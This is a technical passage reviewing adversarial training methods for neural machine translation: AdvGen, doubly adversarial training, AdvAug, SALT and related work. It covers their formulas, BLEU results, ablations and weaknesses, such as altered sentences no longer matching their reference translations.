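The language model consists of two six-layer Transformers, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and a layer that combines their outputs. Cheng and colleagues first trained it on the source sentences of the translation data, so it needed no extra text.

The first is speed, because AdvGen compares ten candidates at each position instead of the whole vocabulary, which has 46,000 entries for Chinese. This may not save much time. Michel and colleagues searched a vocabulary of 40,000 words with the dot product and found it fast enough for adversarial training. The search is one matrix multiplication, about as much work as the translation model's output layer does. The language model also has to score the entire vocabulary to find the ten most likely words.

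The second reason is that likely words should help preserve the sentence's meaning. Without this filter, an unrestricted attack by Michel and colleagues replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building") in the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"). Restricting the attack to nearest neighbours in embedding space gave "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is no better. A good language model should rank both words low in front of "faire cela".

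The third reason is that Cheng and colleagues expect plausible substitutes to keep the embeddings from deteriorating. Models learn what a word means from the words around it, and implausible substitutes would fill the training data with misleading contexts.

### Altering the decoder input

The program runs AdvGen a second time, on the decoder input $z$, to prepare the decoder for its own mistakes. It chooses the positions, candidates and loss differently than in the first run.

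#### Positions

On the source side every position is equally likely. On the target side AdvGen favours words that depend on the source words it has just changed. It finds them with the model's attention weights, which determine how much each source word contributes to the prediction of each target word. If $M_{ij}$ is the weight between source word $i$ and target word $j$, the probability of selecting position $j$ is

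$$P(j) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} M_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in C} M_{ik}},$$

where $C$ is the set of changed source words.

Suppose AdvGen has changed two source words and the translation has four words. The attention weights are $(0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1)$ for the first changed word and $(0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5)$ for the second. Adding the two weights at each position gives 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, which total 2. Dividing by 2 gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.3. The second position is the most likely because the first changed word has a large influence there.

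The paper leaves open two details of this step that anyone who reimplements the method has to settle. A Transformer computes attention in several layers, each with several "heads", and Cheng and colleagues do not say which of these weights they used. They also define $M_{ij}$ for the word $y_j$ that the model predicts, but the decoder input is shifted, so $y_j$ is at position $j+1$. A program that ignored the shift would alter the word before the intended one.

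#### Candidates and loss

For each selected position, AdvGen scores the words of the target language by

$$Q = \lambda\, P_{\text{lm}}(w \mid z_{<i}, z_{>i}) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{mt}}(w \mid z_{<i}, x'),$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The first term comes from a language model for the target language, which sees the words on both sides. The second comes from the translation model itself, which sees only the earlier words and the altered source. A word that the language model considers unlikely can therefore still reach the top ten if the translation model is inclined to write it. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.40, for instance, average to 0.21. This brings in words that the model might wrongly produce after reading the altered sentence.

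AdvGen then chooses among the ten candidates by cosine similarity, as before, but uses the gradient of $-\log P(y \mid x')$. This loss depends on the altered source sentence, so the program has to finish altering the source before this step.

Cheng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.50 for the decoder input in most experiments, so AdvGen selected half of its words. For the smaller English-German model, they used 0.15 for both the encoder and decoder inputs. They describe AdvGen as changing a small fraction of a sentence's words, but that description doesn't fit the decoder input when $\gamma$ is 0.50.

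The altered decoder input only partly resembles the mistakes that a translation model makes in use. The attention weights and the translation model's half of the score depend on the model's actual behaviour, but AdvGen then picks the word whose shift best matches the gradient, and the model may be unlikely to produce that word. AdvGen also scores each position with the original reference words before it, whereas in real decoding one error often leads to another.

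### The robustness loss

The program now has an altered source sentence $x'$ and an altered decoder input $z'$. The robustness loss is

$$-\log P(y \mid x', z').$$

The reference $y$ in this formula is the original one. AdvGen changes what the decoder reads and leaves alone the words it must predict. Take the reference "the film was superb", and suppose AdvGen has replaced two of the four words in the decoder input:

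| Position | Original decoder input | Altered decoder input | Word to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | the |
| 2 | the | this | film |
| 3 | film | actor | was |
| 4 | was | was | superb |

At position 4, the model receives "this actor was" and must predict "superb". The words "this" and "actor" are never targets in the loss. Because the earlier words are now unreliable, relying more on the source sentence can lower the loss, although some of its words have changed too.

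After an error, the original next word is not always the best prediction. If the reference is "one of them is ill" and AdvGen replaces "one" with "two", the model must still predict "is" after "two of them", where "are" would be grammatical. The training teaches the decoder to return to the reference wording rather than to finish the sentence well after an error.

### The full objective

The robustness loss is one of four terms:

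$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}^{x} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}^{y}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary translation loss on the unaltered pair. The last two terms are the losses of the source and target language models, which keep learning during adversarial training. All four terms have the same weight. The language models share their word embeddings with the translation model, so their losses also affect the vectors that AdvGen compares.

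A training step can run as follows:

1. The program runs the translation model on the original pair, which gives the clean loss and the gradients for the source embeddings.
2. AdvGen uses these gradients to produce $x'$.
3. The program runs the model on $x'$ with the original decoder input, which gives the gradients for the decoder's embeddings.
4. AdvGen produces $z'$.
5. The program runs the model on $x'$ and $z'$ to get the robustness loss.
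6. It adds the two language-model losses and updates all the parameters to lower the total.

Step 6 treats $x'$ and $z'$ as fixed training data, so no gradient passes through AdvGen. Miyato and colleagues do the same with their perturbation of a classifier's embeddings. The model therefore learns to translate the altered sentence better, but the update ignores that different parameters would have led AdvGen to choose different words. The next time the pair comes up, AdvGen searches again with the new parameters, so the altered texts don't become outdated as they do when a program generates them only once.

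AdvGen is a crude approximation of the inner maximisation in the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. It picks positions at random, considers ten words at each and uses a linear estimate of their effect, so a low robustness loss is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

Cheng and colleagues report that AdvGen adds at most 20% to the training time of a standard Transformer. This figure probably covers only generating the altered texts, because the six steps above run the translation model three times per pair, compared with once in ordinary training, and also train two language models.

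### What "attack" and "defence" mean here

Cheng and colleagues use "attack" and "defence" in an unusual sense. The attack alters the source sentence during training, and the defence alters the decoder input.

AdvGen makes both alterations by choosing words that raise the translation loss. By the usual definition, the altered decoder input is therefore also an attack, and training on either altered text is a defence. Altering the decoder input is meant to serve as a defence because an altered source sentence leads the decoder into errors, and a decoder trained on faulty input should recover from them better.

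Altering the source sentence imitates an edit that any user of a translation service could make. Ordinary users can't edit the decoder input, because the model writes it, so altering it imitates the model's own mistakes. The model also makes mistakes on unaltered sentences, which may help explain why the method could improve ordinary translation, one of the primary goals that Cheng and colleagues name.

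### Does the reference still fit?

Cheng and colleagues start from the intuition that an ideal model would translate similar sentences similarly. AdvGen changes the source sentence $x$ into $x'$, and the training program pairs $x'$ with the original translation $y$ as a new training example. This pairing is correct only if $x'$ still means the same thing as $x$.

The opening example of *AdvAug* fits this assumption fairly well. It is a Chinese sentence meaning that it was a miracle a plane had not hit "homes or a hospital". Replacing the Chinese word for "or" with one for "and" hardly changes the meaning after "not", so the old translation remains acceptable. However, the Transformer's translation changed from "did not touch down" to "landed at home and hospital".

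The 2019 paper's example replaces "he" with "she", which changes the meaning of the source sentence. If AdvGen made this change during training, it would pair a sentence about a woman with a reference that begins "he is", and the model would be learning to translate "she" as "he".

#### What the language model prevents

The formula for the attack limits the change in meaning, $R(x', x) \le \epsilon$, but AdvGen never computes $R$. Instead, it uses the language model and a limit on the number of changed words. It doesn't reject substitutes based on similarity scores, as TextFooler and A2T do, or use tests of meaning like those Michel and colleagues propose for translation attacks.

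The language model reduces the problem by excluding most of the vocabulary, including nearly all the words that would make the sentence meaningless. It can also use the surrounding words to rule out some changes of meaning. For example, if a sentence later mentions "his wife", "he" is a more likely subject than "she".

But words with opposite meanings often fit the same context. A2T-MLM, the classifier method that took its substitutes from BERT, had the same weakness. In the Chinese example, nothing else in the sentence indicates the person's sex, so "she" would be one of the most likely replacements for "he".

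Because AdvGen uses the gradient to choose substitutes that raise the loss, it can become more likely to choose words that change a sentence's meaning as the model improves. A model that already translated every sentence correctly would give nearly the same translation when a synonym replaced a word. The substitutes that raised its loss the most would be those that changed the meaning, because the correct translation of the new sentence would no longer match the old reference.

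#### How much harm a wrong reference does

The clean data limit the damage because they keep most of the model's examples correct. Suppose the training data contain 100 sentences with "he" and 100 with "she". Each appears once unaltered and once in altered form, and AdvGen selects the pronoun in a quarter of the altered copies. If it always exchanged the two pronouns, "she" would appear in 200 source sentences: 100 unaltered ones, 75 altered ones that kept the pronoun and 25 that used to contain "he". The reference would be wrong in those last 25, or 12.5%. If "she" replaced "he" in a tenth of the selected cases, the share would be 1.4%. In both cases, the model might still assign a somewhat lower probability to the correct pronoun.

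Cheng and colleagues report no check by human readers, so it is unknown how often AdvGen changes the meaning of a sentence. Their model's validation scores were lower when AdvGen changed half of the source words than when it changed a quarter. This could be because the reference translations no longer matched the changed sentences, or because the source lost too much information.

This problem does not arise in the same form for the decoder input, because the altered version is meant to contain errors.

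### Attempts to repair the mismatch

*AdvAug* acknowledges that it is a challenge to ensure that the noisy examples are still valid translation pairs, but it keeps the assumption that all altered versions of a sentence have the same translation. The 2019 method trains the model to predict the exact words of the reference, while *AdvAug* trains it to reproduce its own predicted probabilities for the original pair. If the model gave "film" 70% and "movie" 20% on the original pair, it should give them the same probabilities on the altered pair. The paper reports that this works better than using the reference words. However, it does not help with "he" and "she", because the probabilities still come from the original sentence.

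Tan, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, try to make the assumption true more often. "Doubly-trained" refers to two models, one translating from Chinese to English, say, and the other from English to Chinese. They share one set of Chinese embeddings. The program freezes everything else and changes these embeddings to minimise

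$$-\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_1 + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the loss of the Chinese-to-English model and $\mathcal{L}_2$ that of the English-to-Chinese model. The embeddings therefore move in directions that harm the first model and spare the second. To alter a sentence, the program replaces a word with the one whose old embedding is closest to the word's new embedding. It also deletes some words at random.

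In a test of the first stage alone, the Chinese-to-English model had a BLEU score of 0.3 after 20 rounds of these changes, while the English-to-Chinese model still scored 33.5. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes preserve meaning. The evidence is indirect, because the English-to-Chinese model never takes an altered Chinese sentence as input. Its score shows that it can still translate into Chinese with the changed embeddings, but does not prove that any particular substitute has the original word's meaning.

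Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, give up the assumption altogether. They count the 2019 method among those that require an unchanged meaning, and object that replacing a word can reverse it. In their example, a Chinese word for "huge" becomes one for "light", after which the original translation is no longer a fair standard. Their program changes both sides of the pair:

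1. It works out which phrases in the source and the reference correspond to each other.
2. It hides a source phrase, and a language model fills the gap with a new one.
3. It hides the matching phrase in the reference. A second language model, which reads the altered source sentence as well as the rest of the reference, fills that gap.

In one example, the Chinese phrase for "support" became the phrase for "oppose", and the reference translation, "we resolutely support measures taken by our government", changed in the same way. This reversed the meaning, but the Chinese sentence and its translation still match.

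This repair has its own drawbacks. A language model writes part of each new reference, so a bad choice in step 3 creates the kind of mismatch the method is meant to avoid. Lai and colleagues also generate their altered pairs in advance and add them to the training data, whereas AdvGen searches for new substitutes as the model changes.

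## What doubly adversarial training achieved on clean and noisy text

Doubly adversarial training raised BLEU on every clean test set that Cheng and colleagues report, despite the risk of mismatched references. They trained each Transformer from scratch and scored a single finished model. Averaging several saved versions usually raises scores a little, but they did not do this.

### Gains on clean text

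The Chinese-to-English test sets came from yearly evaluations by NIST, the US standards agency. The researchers used the 2006 set as the validation set to choose the method's settings. The last two columns of the table use a second baseline, an ordinary Transformer that Cheng and colleagues reported a year later in *AdvAug*.

| NIST set | Ordinary training, 2019 | Doubly adversarial | Gain | Ordinary training, 2020 | Gain |
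|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 (validation) | 44.59 | 46.95 | 2.36 | 44.57 | 2.38 |
| 2002 | 44.82 | 47.06 | 2.24 | 45.49 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 43.68 | 46.48 | 2.80 | 44.55 | 1.93 |
| 2004 | 45.60 | 47.39 | 1.79 | 46.20 | 1.19 |
| 2005 | 44.57 | 46.58 | 2.01 | 44.96 | 1.62 |
| 2008 | 35.07 | 37.38 | 2.31 | 35.11 | 2.27 |
| Mean without 2006 | 42.75 | 44.98 | 2.23 | 43.26 | 1.72 |

The average gain over the 2019 baseline was 2.25 points across all six sets. Leaving out the validation set hardly changes this average, so choosing the settings on that set did not inflate the result much.

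In English-to-German translation, BLEU rose by 1.04 points for the smaller Transformer, from 27.30 to 28.34, and by 1.61 points for the larger one, from 28.40 to 30.01. The larger model's embeddings have 1,024 coordinates instead of 512.

The abstract of Cheng and colleagues' paper reports improvements of 2.8 and 1.6 points. These are the largest gains, on the 2003 NIST set and with the larger English-German model respectively. Cheng (2019) repeats both numbers in *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, a post on Google's research blog, without mentioning that they are the largest.

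BLEU points are also not equivalent across the two tasks. Each NIST sentence has four reference translations, as Lai and colleagues note, and an output can earn credit for matching any of them. This is one reason the Chinese-English scores are so much higher.

### How strong the baseline was

Measured against the 2020 baseline, the average gain on the five test sets falls from 2.23 to 1.72 points, and the headline gain on the 2003 set falls from 2.80 to 1.93. The two baselines have nearly the same validation score but differ by 0.87 points on the 2003 set.

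The lower figure is not clearly the better estimate, because *AdvAug* compares a new baseline with reprinted 2019 scores for doubly adversarial training. If a change in the training setup improved the baseline, it might have improved the method too. Outside evidence also supports the older baseline. Lai and colleagues trained an ordinary Transformer of the same size on almost the same data, and it averaged 42.72 on the five test sets, very close to the 2019 baseline's 42.75. A gain of about two points is therefore a reasonable estimate.

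The half-point gap between the 2019 and 2020 baselines also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. The 2019 paper reports one run per setting and no significance tests. A gain of two points on every test set is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be.

The English-German baseline looks normal too. *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training* (Takase and Kiyono, 2021) reports scores of 27.13 and 28.46 for ordinary Transformers on the same test set, measured with a scoring program that often gives slightly lower values.

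*AdvAug* reports further results for the 2019 method on other data. In English-to-French translation, with only 230,000 training pairs, the method raised BLEU by 0.98 points on one test set and 1.89 on another. On the English-German validation set, the smaller model gained only 0.54 points, about half its gain on the test set.

### Cheaper ways to gain BLEU

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with several others on the smaller Transformer. The table gives the mean over the five NIST test sets.

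| Training | Mean BLEU | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.75 | |
| Gradient perturbation of source embeddings | 43.56 | 0.81 |
| Word dropout | 43.57 | 0.82 |
| SwitchOut | 43.87 | 1.12 |
| Stability training with replaced words | 43.95 | 1.21 |
| Doubly adversarial | 44.98 | 2.23 |
| Back-translation, with extra English text | 44.87 | 2.12 |
| Doubly adversarial and back-translation | 46.55 | 3.80 |

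The gradient perturbation applies Miyato and colleagues' classifier method to translation. Word dropout zeroes each source word's embedding with 10% probability, and SwitchOut replaces random words in both the source and target sentences. Stability training comes from *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, an earlier paper that also has Yong Cheng as first author.

SwitchOut uses no gradients and no language model, yet it produced half the gain of doubly adversarial training. It is the nearest thing here to the random-noise control that Miyato and colleagues ran for classifiers, but it does not isolate the effect of AdvGen's gradient. Isolating that effect would require a model trained with the same replacement ratios and the same ten candidates per word, but with the substitute drawn at random, and the paper does not include one. The paper also describes a search for the best settings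 of its own method but none for the other methods, which may have produced somewhat larger gains with similar tuning.

Back-translation needs extra text in the target language. Cheng and colleagues took 1.2 million English sentences from a news archive, translated them into Chinese with a second model, and trained on these pairs and the original data. This model scored higher than the doubly adversarial model on the 2002, 2003 and 2004 sets and lower on the other two. They write that their method outperforms back-translation, but its average score is only 0.11 points higher. *AdvAug* includes a noisier form of back-translation as a baseline, which averages 45.22 and beats the doubly adversarial method on four of the five sets.

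Back-translation is therefore about as good for someone with plenty of text in the target language. Adding doubly adversarial training to back-translation raised the average by another 1.68 points, so the adversarial examples evidently help in a way that more text does not.

### Translating text with swapped words

For the noise test, Cheng and colleagues replaced a fixed fraction of the words in each sentence of the 2006 validation set with words that had similar embeddings. They generated 100 noisy versions of each sentence and used a language model to pick the best one.

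The table gives BLEU scores against the original references, except in the last column, which gives the BLEU score of each model's output on the noisiest text against its own output on clean text. A score of 100 in that column would mean that the noise did not change the output.

| Training | Clean | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 15% swapped | Agreement with own clean output at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
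| Ordinary | 44.59 | 41.54 | 38.84 | 35.71 | 52.50 |
| Gradient perturbation of embeddings | 45.11 | 42.11 | 39.39 | 36.44 | 53.51 |
| Stability training with replaced words | 45.78 | 42.90 | 40.58 | 38.46 | 56.11 |
| Doubly adversarial | 46.95 | 44.20 | 41.71 | 39.89 | 60.70 |

Doubly adversarial training led ordinary training by 2.36 points on clean text and by 4.18 points with 15% of words swapped. More than half of the larger lead already existed on clean text, so the evidence for robustness is the remaining 1.82 points. With the swapped words, the ordinary model kept 80% of its clean score and the doubly adversarial model kept 85%.

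Doubly adversarial training's lead over stability training barely grew, from 1.17 to 1.43 points. The two methods' agreement scores differ more clearly, at 60.70 and 56.11.

*Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) likewise measures the relative loss of quality and the consistency of the output separately. The two results can differ because the consistency measure does not depend on whether a translation is right.

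In one example from the 2019 paper, a Chinese sentence describes close friendship between China and Russia, and the noise replaced one word for "close" with another. The ordinary Transformer then wrote "the two countries" instead of still naming them. The doubly adversarial model still named both, and changed only "reflects" to "embodied".

#### Why this was not an attack

The program generated the noise without using the models under test. From 100 versions of a sentence, the test used the one that the language model scored highest, whereas an attacker would submit the one that damaged the translation most. The main text of the paper reports no attack on a finished model, not even with AdvGen. The scores are therefore little evidence of how the model would perform under a deliberate attack.

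The test noise also resembled the training data. Cheng describes the procedure for adding it as similar to AdvGen, since both swap in plausible words. *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that its own word-replacement training did especially well on replacement noise, and attributed this to the match between training and test noise. The same explanation would fit the results of doubly adversarial training.

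Scoring against the original references causes a further problem. Lai and colleagues, who used this kind of swap in their own tests, suspect that it sometimes reversed the meaning of a sentence. When that happens, an accurate translation of the altered sentence loses BLEU, and a translation that doesn't reflect the swap scores better. Doubly adversarial training also rewards ignoring swaps, so some of its advantage may come from ignoring changes that the model should have translated. The size of this effect is unknown because no human readers checked the noisy sentences.

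### Which part did the work

Cheng and colleagues also trained models with parts of the method removed. The scores are for the clean 2006 validation set.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Translation loss only | 44.59 |
| With the two language-model losses | 45.08 |
| With the language-model losses and altered source sentences | 45.23 |
| With the language-model losses and altered decoder input | 46.26 |
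| With both altered inputs, without the language-model losses | 46.61 |
| Full method | 46.95 |

Altering the decoder input contributed most, adding 1.18 points on top of the language-model losses. Altering the source added only 0.15, and altering both added 1.87. The language-model losses alone raised the score by about half a point, presumably because the language models share their word embeddings with the translation model.

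The paper states that removing the altered decoder input lowers the score by 1.87 points, but the scores in its table, 46.95 and 45.23, differ by 1.72. The 1.87-point drop occurs when both altered inputs are removed and only the language-model losses remain. The error does not affect the ranking, because removing the altered source lowers the score by 0.69 points and removing the language-model losses lowers it by 0.34.

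The share of replaced words mattered much more in the source than in the decoder input. When AdvGen replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of the words in the decoder input and none in the source, BLEU was 46.19, 46.26 and 46.14. When it replaced only source words, BLEU was 44.25 at 50% and 44.18 at 75%, both lower than with ordinary training. Over all the combinations Cheng and colleagues tried, BLEU ranged from 44.18 to 46.95, a wider spread than the method's average gain. They call the method relatively insensitive to these ratios, but that is true only of the decoder ratio.

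### Defence or regularisation?

The ablation used clean text, where there is no attack to defend against, but Cheng and colleagues cite it to support their view that the altered decoder input works as a defence. The model with only the decoder input altered was trained and tested on unaltered source sentences, and it still achieved 63% of the improvement from altering both inputs.

This suggests a regularising effect. A decoder that always receives a flawless reference may learn to rely on memorised word sequences, and corrupting half of its input discourages this. The ordinary model did overfit the Chinese-English data, as its validation score in *AdvAug* peaked after about 20,000 training iterations and then declined.

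The gains on clean text could also come from practice in recovering from the model's own mistakes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2019) pursued this idea without adversarial search in *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation*. During training, they gave the decoder a mixture of reference words and words the model had predicted, and report significant improvements in Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translation. Their result shows that gains of this kind do not require adversarially chosen words, but it is consistent with both regularisation and recovery from errors.

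Takase and Kiyono found evidence for regularisation in English-German models. They replaced random words, or set random embeddings to zero, in both the source and the decoder input. For the larger Transformer, this raised average BLEU over seven test sets from 26.88 to as much as 27.57. It also lowered the validation loss early in training. That loss is normally computed with the reference words as decoder input, so recovery from the model's own errors cannot explain the decrease. The smaller Transformer gained at most 0.08 points from these simple methods. Doubly adversarial training also helped the larger English-German model more, as one would expect if larger models overfit more. *Bi-SimCut* (2022) presents a simple regulariser, which erases parts of the input and penalises changes in the prediction, as a strong baseline for methods that perturb the input.

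In Takase and Kiyono's English-German experiments, replacing words only in the decoder input of the larger model raised BLEU by at most 0.11 points, whereas replacing words only in the source raised it by about 0.4, the opposite of the pattern in the Chinese-English ablation. The amount of corruption may explain the difference, because they replaced no more than 10% of the words, while AdvGen selected 50% in the decoder input. The language pair may matter too, but the 2019 paper has no ablation for English to German. Their simple methods also did not match AdvGen's best result. On the test set that both papers used, the larger model reached at most 28.98 BLEU with these methods and 30.01 with doubly adversarial training, although the scoring programs differed.

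One result in the ablation favours the idea of a defence. Altering the decoder input added 1.18 points when the source was intact and 1.72 when the source was also altered, so the decoder training helped more when there were source errors to compensate for. However, with an intact source, AdvGen could not use attention weights to find the affected target words and chose positions at random. The extra half point could instead come from better-chosen positions or from variation between runs.

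An ablation on noisy text would test the defence more directly. If altered decoder input protects the model from source errors, a model trained without it should lose more BLEU as noise increases. The paper's main text includes no such ablation, so the 1.82-point increase in the model's lead under noise cannot be attributed to either half of the method.

Robustness to swapped words does not require an adversarial search either. Takase and Kiyono replaced 10% of the source words in their test sets with random words, which lowered the ordinary model's average from 26.88 to 17.80. A model trained with gradient perturbations of the embeddings scored 18.08, while one trained on random swaps between words with similar embeddings scored 23.13.

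### Training time and replication

Cheng and colleagues report an overhead of at most 20% for their 2019 method, but that figure probably leaves out the additional passes through the translation model. Measurements by Takase and Kiyono support this. In their tests, training with embedding perturbations took more than twice as long as ordinary training for the smaller Transformer and three times as long for the larger one. They expect the 2019 method to be slower still because it also runs language models, so anyone planning to use it should probably allow at least twice the ordinary training time.

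The extra computation alone does not explain the Chinese-English gains, because the ordinary model was already overfitting and more training would not have helped it.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the clean-text results. Takase and Kiyono discuss the method but did not rerun it, and the same is true of Lai and colleagues. The closest thing to an outside test is *PAEG* (2022), which compares AdvGen with its own phrase-replacement method on the larger Transformer and reports that its own method is more robust to random replacements, switched words and synonym swaps. That comparison does not confirm or refute AdvGen's two-point gain over ordinary training. The evidence for that gain still comes from the team that invented the method, and from models trained from scratch rather than large pretrained translators.

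## Other adversarial training methods for translation

Between 2018 and 2021, several other methods changed what the training program perturbs in a translation model or how the model learns from the perturbations. Most aimed to translate clean text better. Two studies also attacked the trained models, which the 2019 paper on doubly adversarial training did not do in its main text.

### A discriminator that looks for noise

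*Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2018) starts from an observation about an ordinary model. When the researchers replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym, about 70% of the translations changed. Their remedy, adversarial stability training, pushes the encoder to produce nearly the same vectors for a sentence and an altered copy, so that the decoder receives almost the same input either way. A training step works like this:

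1. The program alters the source sentence. One version of the method replaces a fifth of the words, and another adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every word embedding.
2. The encoder converts the original and the altered sentence into vectors.
3. A discriminator, here a small convolutional network, reads each set of vectors and estimates the probability that it came from the original.
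4. The program updates the discriminator to make this estimate better and the encoder to make it worse.
5. The encoder and decoder also learn to produce the reference translation from both sets of vectors.

The word "adversarial" refers to the contest in step 4. The method alters inputs at random and does not search for ones on which the model fails. By the end of training, the discriminator's loss was about 0.68. A discriminator that always output a probability of 50% would have an average loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so the encoder had made the two kinds of input almost indistinguishable to the discriminator.

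The table gives BLEU scores on the Chinese-to-English validation set. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer, so the scores are not comparable with those from the later methods.

| Training | Clean | 5 words replaced | 5 words swapped with a neighbour | 5 words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.38 | 21.03 | 32.96 | 28.65 |
| Stability training, replaced words | 43.57 | 30.42 | 36.16 | 31.77 |
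| Stability training, Gaussian noise | 44.44 | 24.57 | 35.81 | 30.90 |

Training with Gaussian noise gave the best translations of clean text but little extra protection against replaced words. It scored 3.1 points higher than ordinary training on clean text and 3.5 points higher when five words were replaced. The version trained on replaced words scored 2.2 points higher than ordinary training on clean text and 9.4 points higher when five words were replaced.

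One reason may be that the training replacements were more random than the paper suggests. The program is supposed to favour words of similar meaning by picking each word with a probability proportional to $\exp(\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original word. However, this formula hardly favours similar words. If a vocabulary has 30,000 words, of which ten are synonyms with a cosine of 0.8 and the rest have a cosine of 0, the program would choose a synonym less than 0.1% of the time. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the model trained mostly on unrelated words, which the replacement test also inserts.

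Despite the method's name, most of the improvement came from training the model to translate randomly altered sentences rather than from the discriminator. Removing the translation loss on those sentences lowered the clean score from 43.57 to 41.91, while removing the discriminator lowered it to 42.93.

### Perturbing the embeddings on both sides

Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019) adapted Miyato and colleagues' classifier method to translation in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*. A translation model has embeddings for the source sentence and for the decoder input, so they could add the gradient step to either or both. They could compute the step from the loss on the reference translation or, as in virtual adversarial training, from the change in the model's own predictions. They tried all the combinations, using no extra unlabelled text for the virtual version.

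The table gives their English-to-German BLEU scores for Transformers on the 2013 and 2014 TED talk test sets. An ordinary Transformer scored 29.15 on the 2013 set and 25.19 on the 2014 set.

| Embeddings perturbed | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 29.04 / 25.16 | 29.95 / 26.00 |
| Decoder input only | 28.95 / 25.75 | 29.62 / 25.88 |
| Both | 29.61 / 25.78 | 30.13 / 26.06 |

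Each score is an average over five trained models, so differences of half a point are more credible here than in the 2019 doubly adversarial paper, which used single runs. Virtual adversarial training was better in every position. The researchers attribute this to "label leaking", in which a perturbation computed from the correct translation carries some information about it, and the model can learn to use that information even though it will be missing at test time.

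Altering the decoder input helped less than it did in doubly adversarial training, where it produced most of the gain. For an LSTM, virtual adversarial perturbation of the decoder input alone lowered the 2014 score from 23.98 to 23.20.

Perturbing both the source and target sides with the virtual adversarial loss raised BLEU by 0.7 to 1.2 points across four translation directions. When Sato and colleagues added back-translated sentences to the training data, the average gain rose from 0.9 to 1.2 points. If the method only prevented overfitting, the gain should have shrunk, because more data should leave less overfitting to prevent. The method may also help because back-translated source sentences contain machine errors, and a model that tolerates small changes in its input may make better use of these sentences.

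### Anticipating the attacker's response

Doubly adversarial training and most embedding methods treat the perturbation as fixed when they update the model. SALT, a method by Zuo and colleagues, drops this simplification. It is based on the Stackelberg game in economics, in which one firm moves first, anticipating its competitor's response. In SALT, the model moves first and the attacker responds.

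Let $\delta(\theta)$ be the perturbation that the attack finds when the model has parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(\delta, \theta)$ be the penalty for a change in the prediction. The full derivative of the penalty is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}.$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. The second measures how a change in the parameters would change the attack.

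In a one-parameter example, the model computes $\theta x$, and the penalty is the squared change in its output, $(\theta\delta)^2$, when the input changes by $\delta$. The attack starts from $\delta = 0.1$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.5. At $\theta = 1$, the gradient of the penalty with respect to $\delta$ is 0.2, so the step moves $\delta$ to 0.2. With $\delta$ held at 0.2, the derivative of the penalty with respect to $\theta$ is 0.08. But a larger $\theta$ would also have made the attack's step longer, which adds another 0.08. Accounting for this effect therefore doubles the derivative to 0.16, so a gradient descent step on the penalty reduces $\theta$ by twice as much.

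To compute the second term, the program differentiates through each gradient step of the attack. Zuo and colleagues estimate that two backward passes make up most of the computation for each step, and they found that one or two attack steps were enough. The approach needs a perturbation that changes smoothly with the parameters. AdvGen's word replacements don't meet this requirement, because the chosen word stays the same under most small parameter changes and then switches abruptly to another.

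The next table compares BLEU scores on clean text. Zuo and colleagues adapted FreeLB and SMART from text classification to translation, and perturbed both the source and target sides in all the methods. The first three columns are averages of three runs.

| Training | English–Vietnamese | German–English | French–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 133,000 | 161,000 | 224,000 | 4.5 million |
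| Ordinary | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 29.0 |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 29.6 |

SMART is the most informative comparison because, like SALT, it penalises changes in the prediction, but it ignores the attacker's response. SALT beat SMART by 0.8 to 1.3 points on the small datasets and by 0.5 on the large one. SALT was also less sensitive to the size of the perturbation. On German to English, SMART's score fell steadily as the permitted length of the perturbation rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while SALT's stayed high over a wide range. The researchers deliberately kept the attack weak, so these results are weak evidence of how either method performs on altered input.

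### AdvAug: mixing altered versions of a sentence

*AdvAug*, the 2020 successor to doubly adversarial training, keeps AdvGen but no longer trains the model directly on the sentences that AdvGen produces. It mixes them first. For each sentence pair, the program does the following:

1. It runs AdvGen to obtain two altered versions of the pair, $(x', y')$ and $(x'', y'')$, each with its own altered source sentence and decoder input.
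2. It draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the embeddings of the two source sentences, position by position:

$$e(\tilde{x}_i) = \lambda\, e(x_i') + (1-\lambda)\, e(x_i'').$$

3. It mixes the two decoder inputs in the same way, with the same $\lambda$.
4. It runs the model on the mixture and trains it to reproduce the probabilities that it predicted for the original pair, which serve as a "soft target" in place of the reference words.

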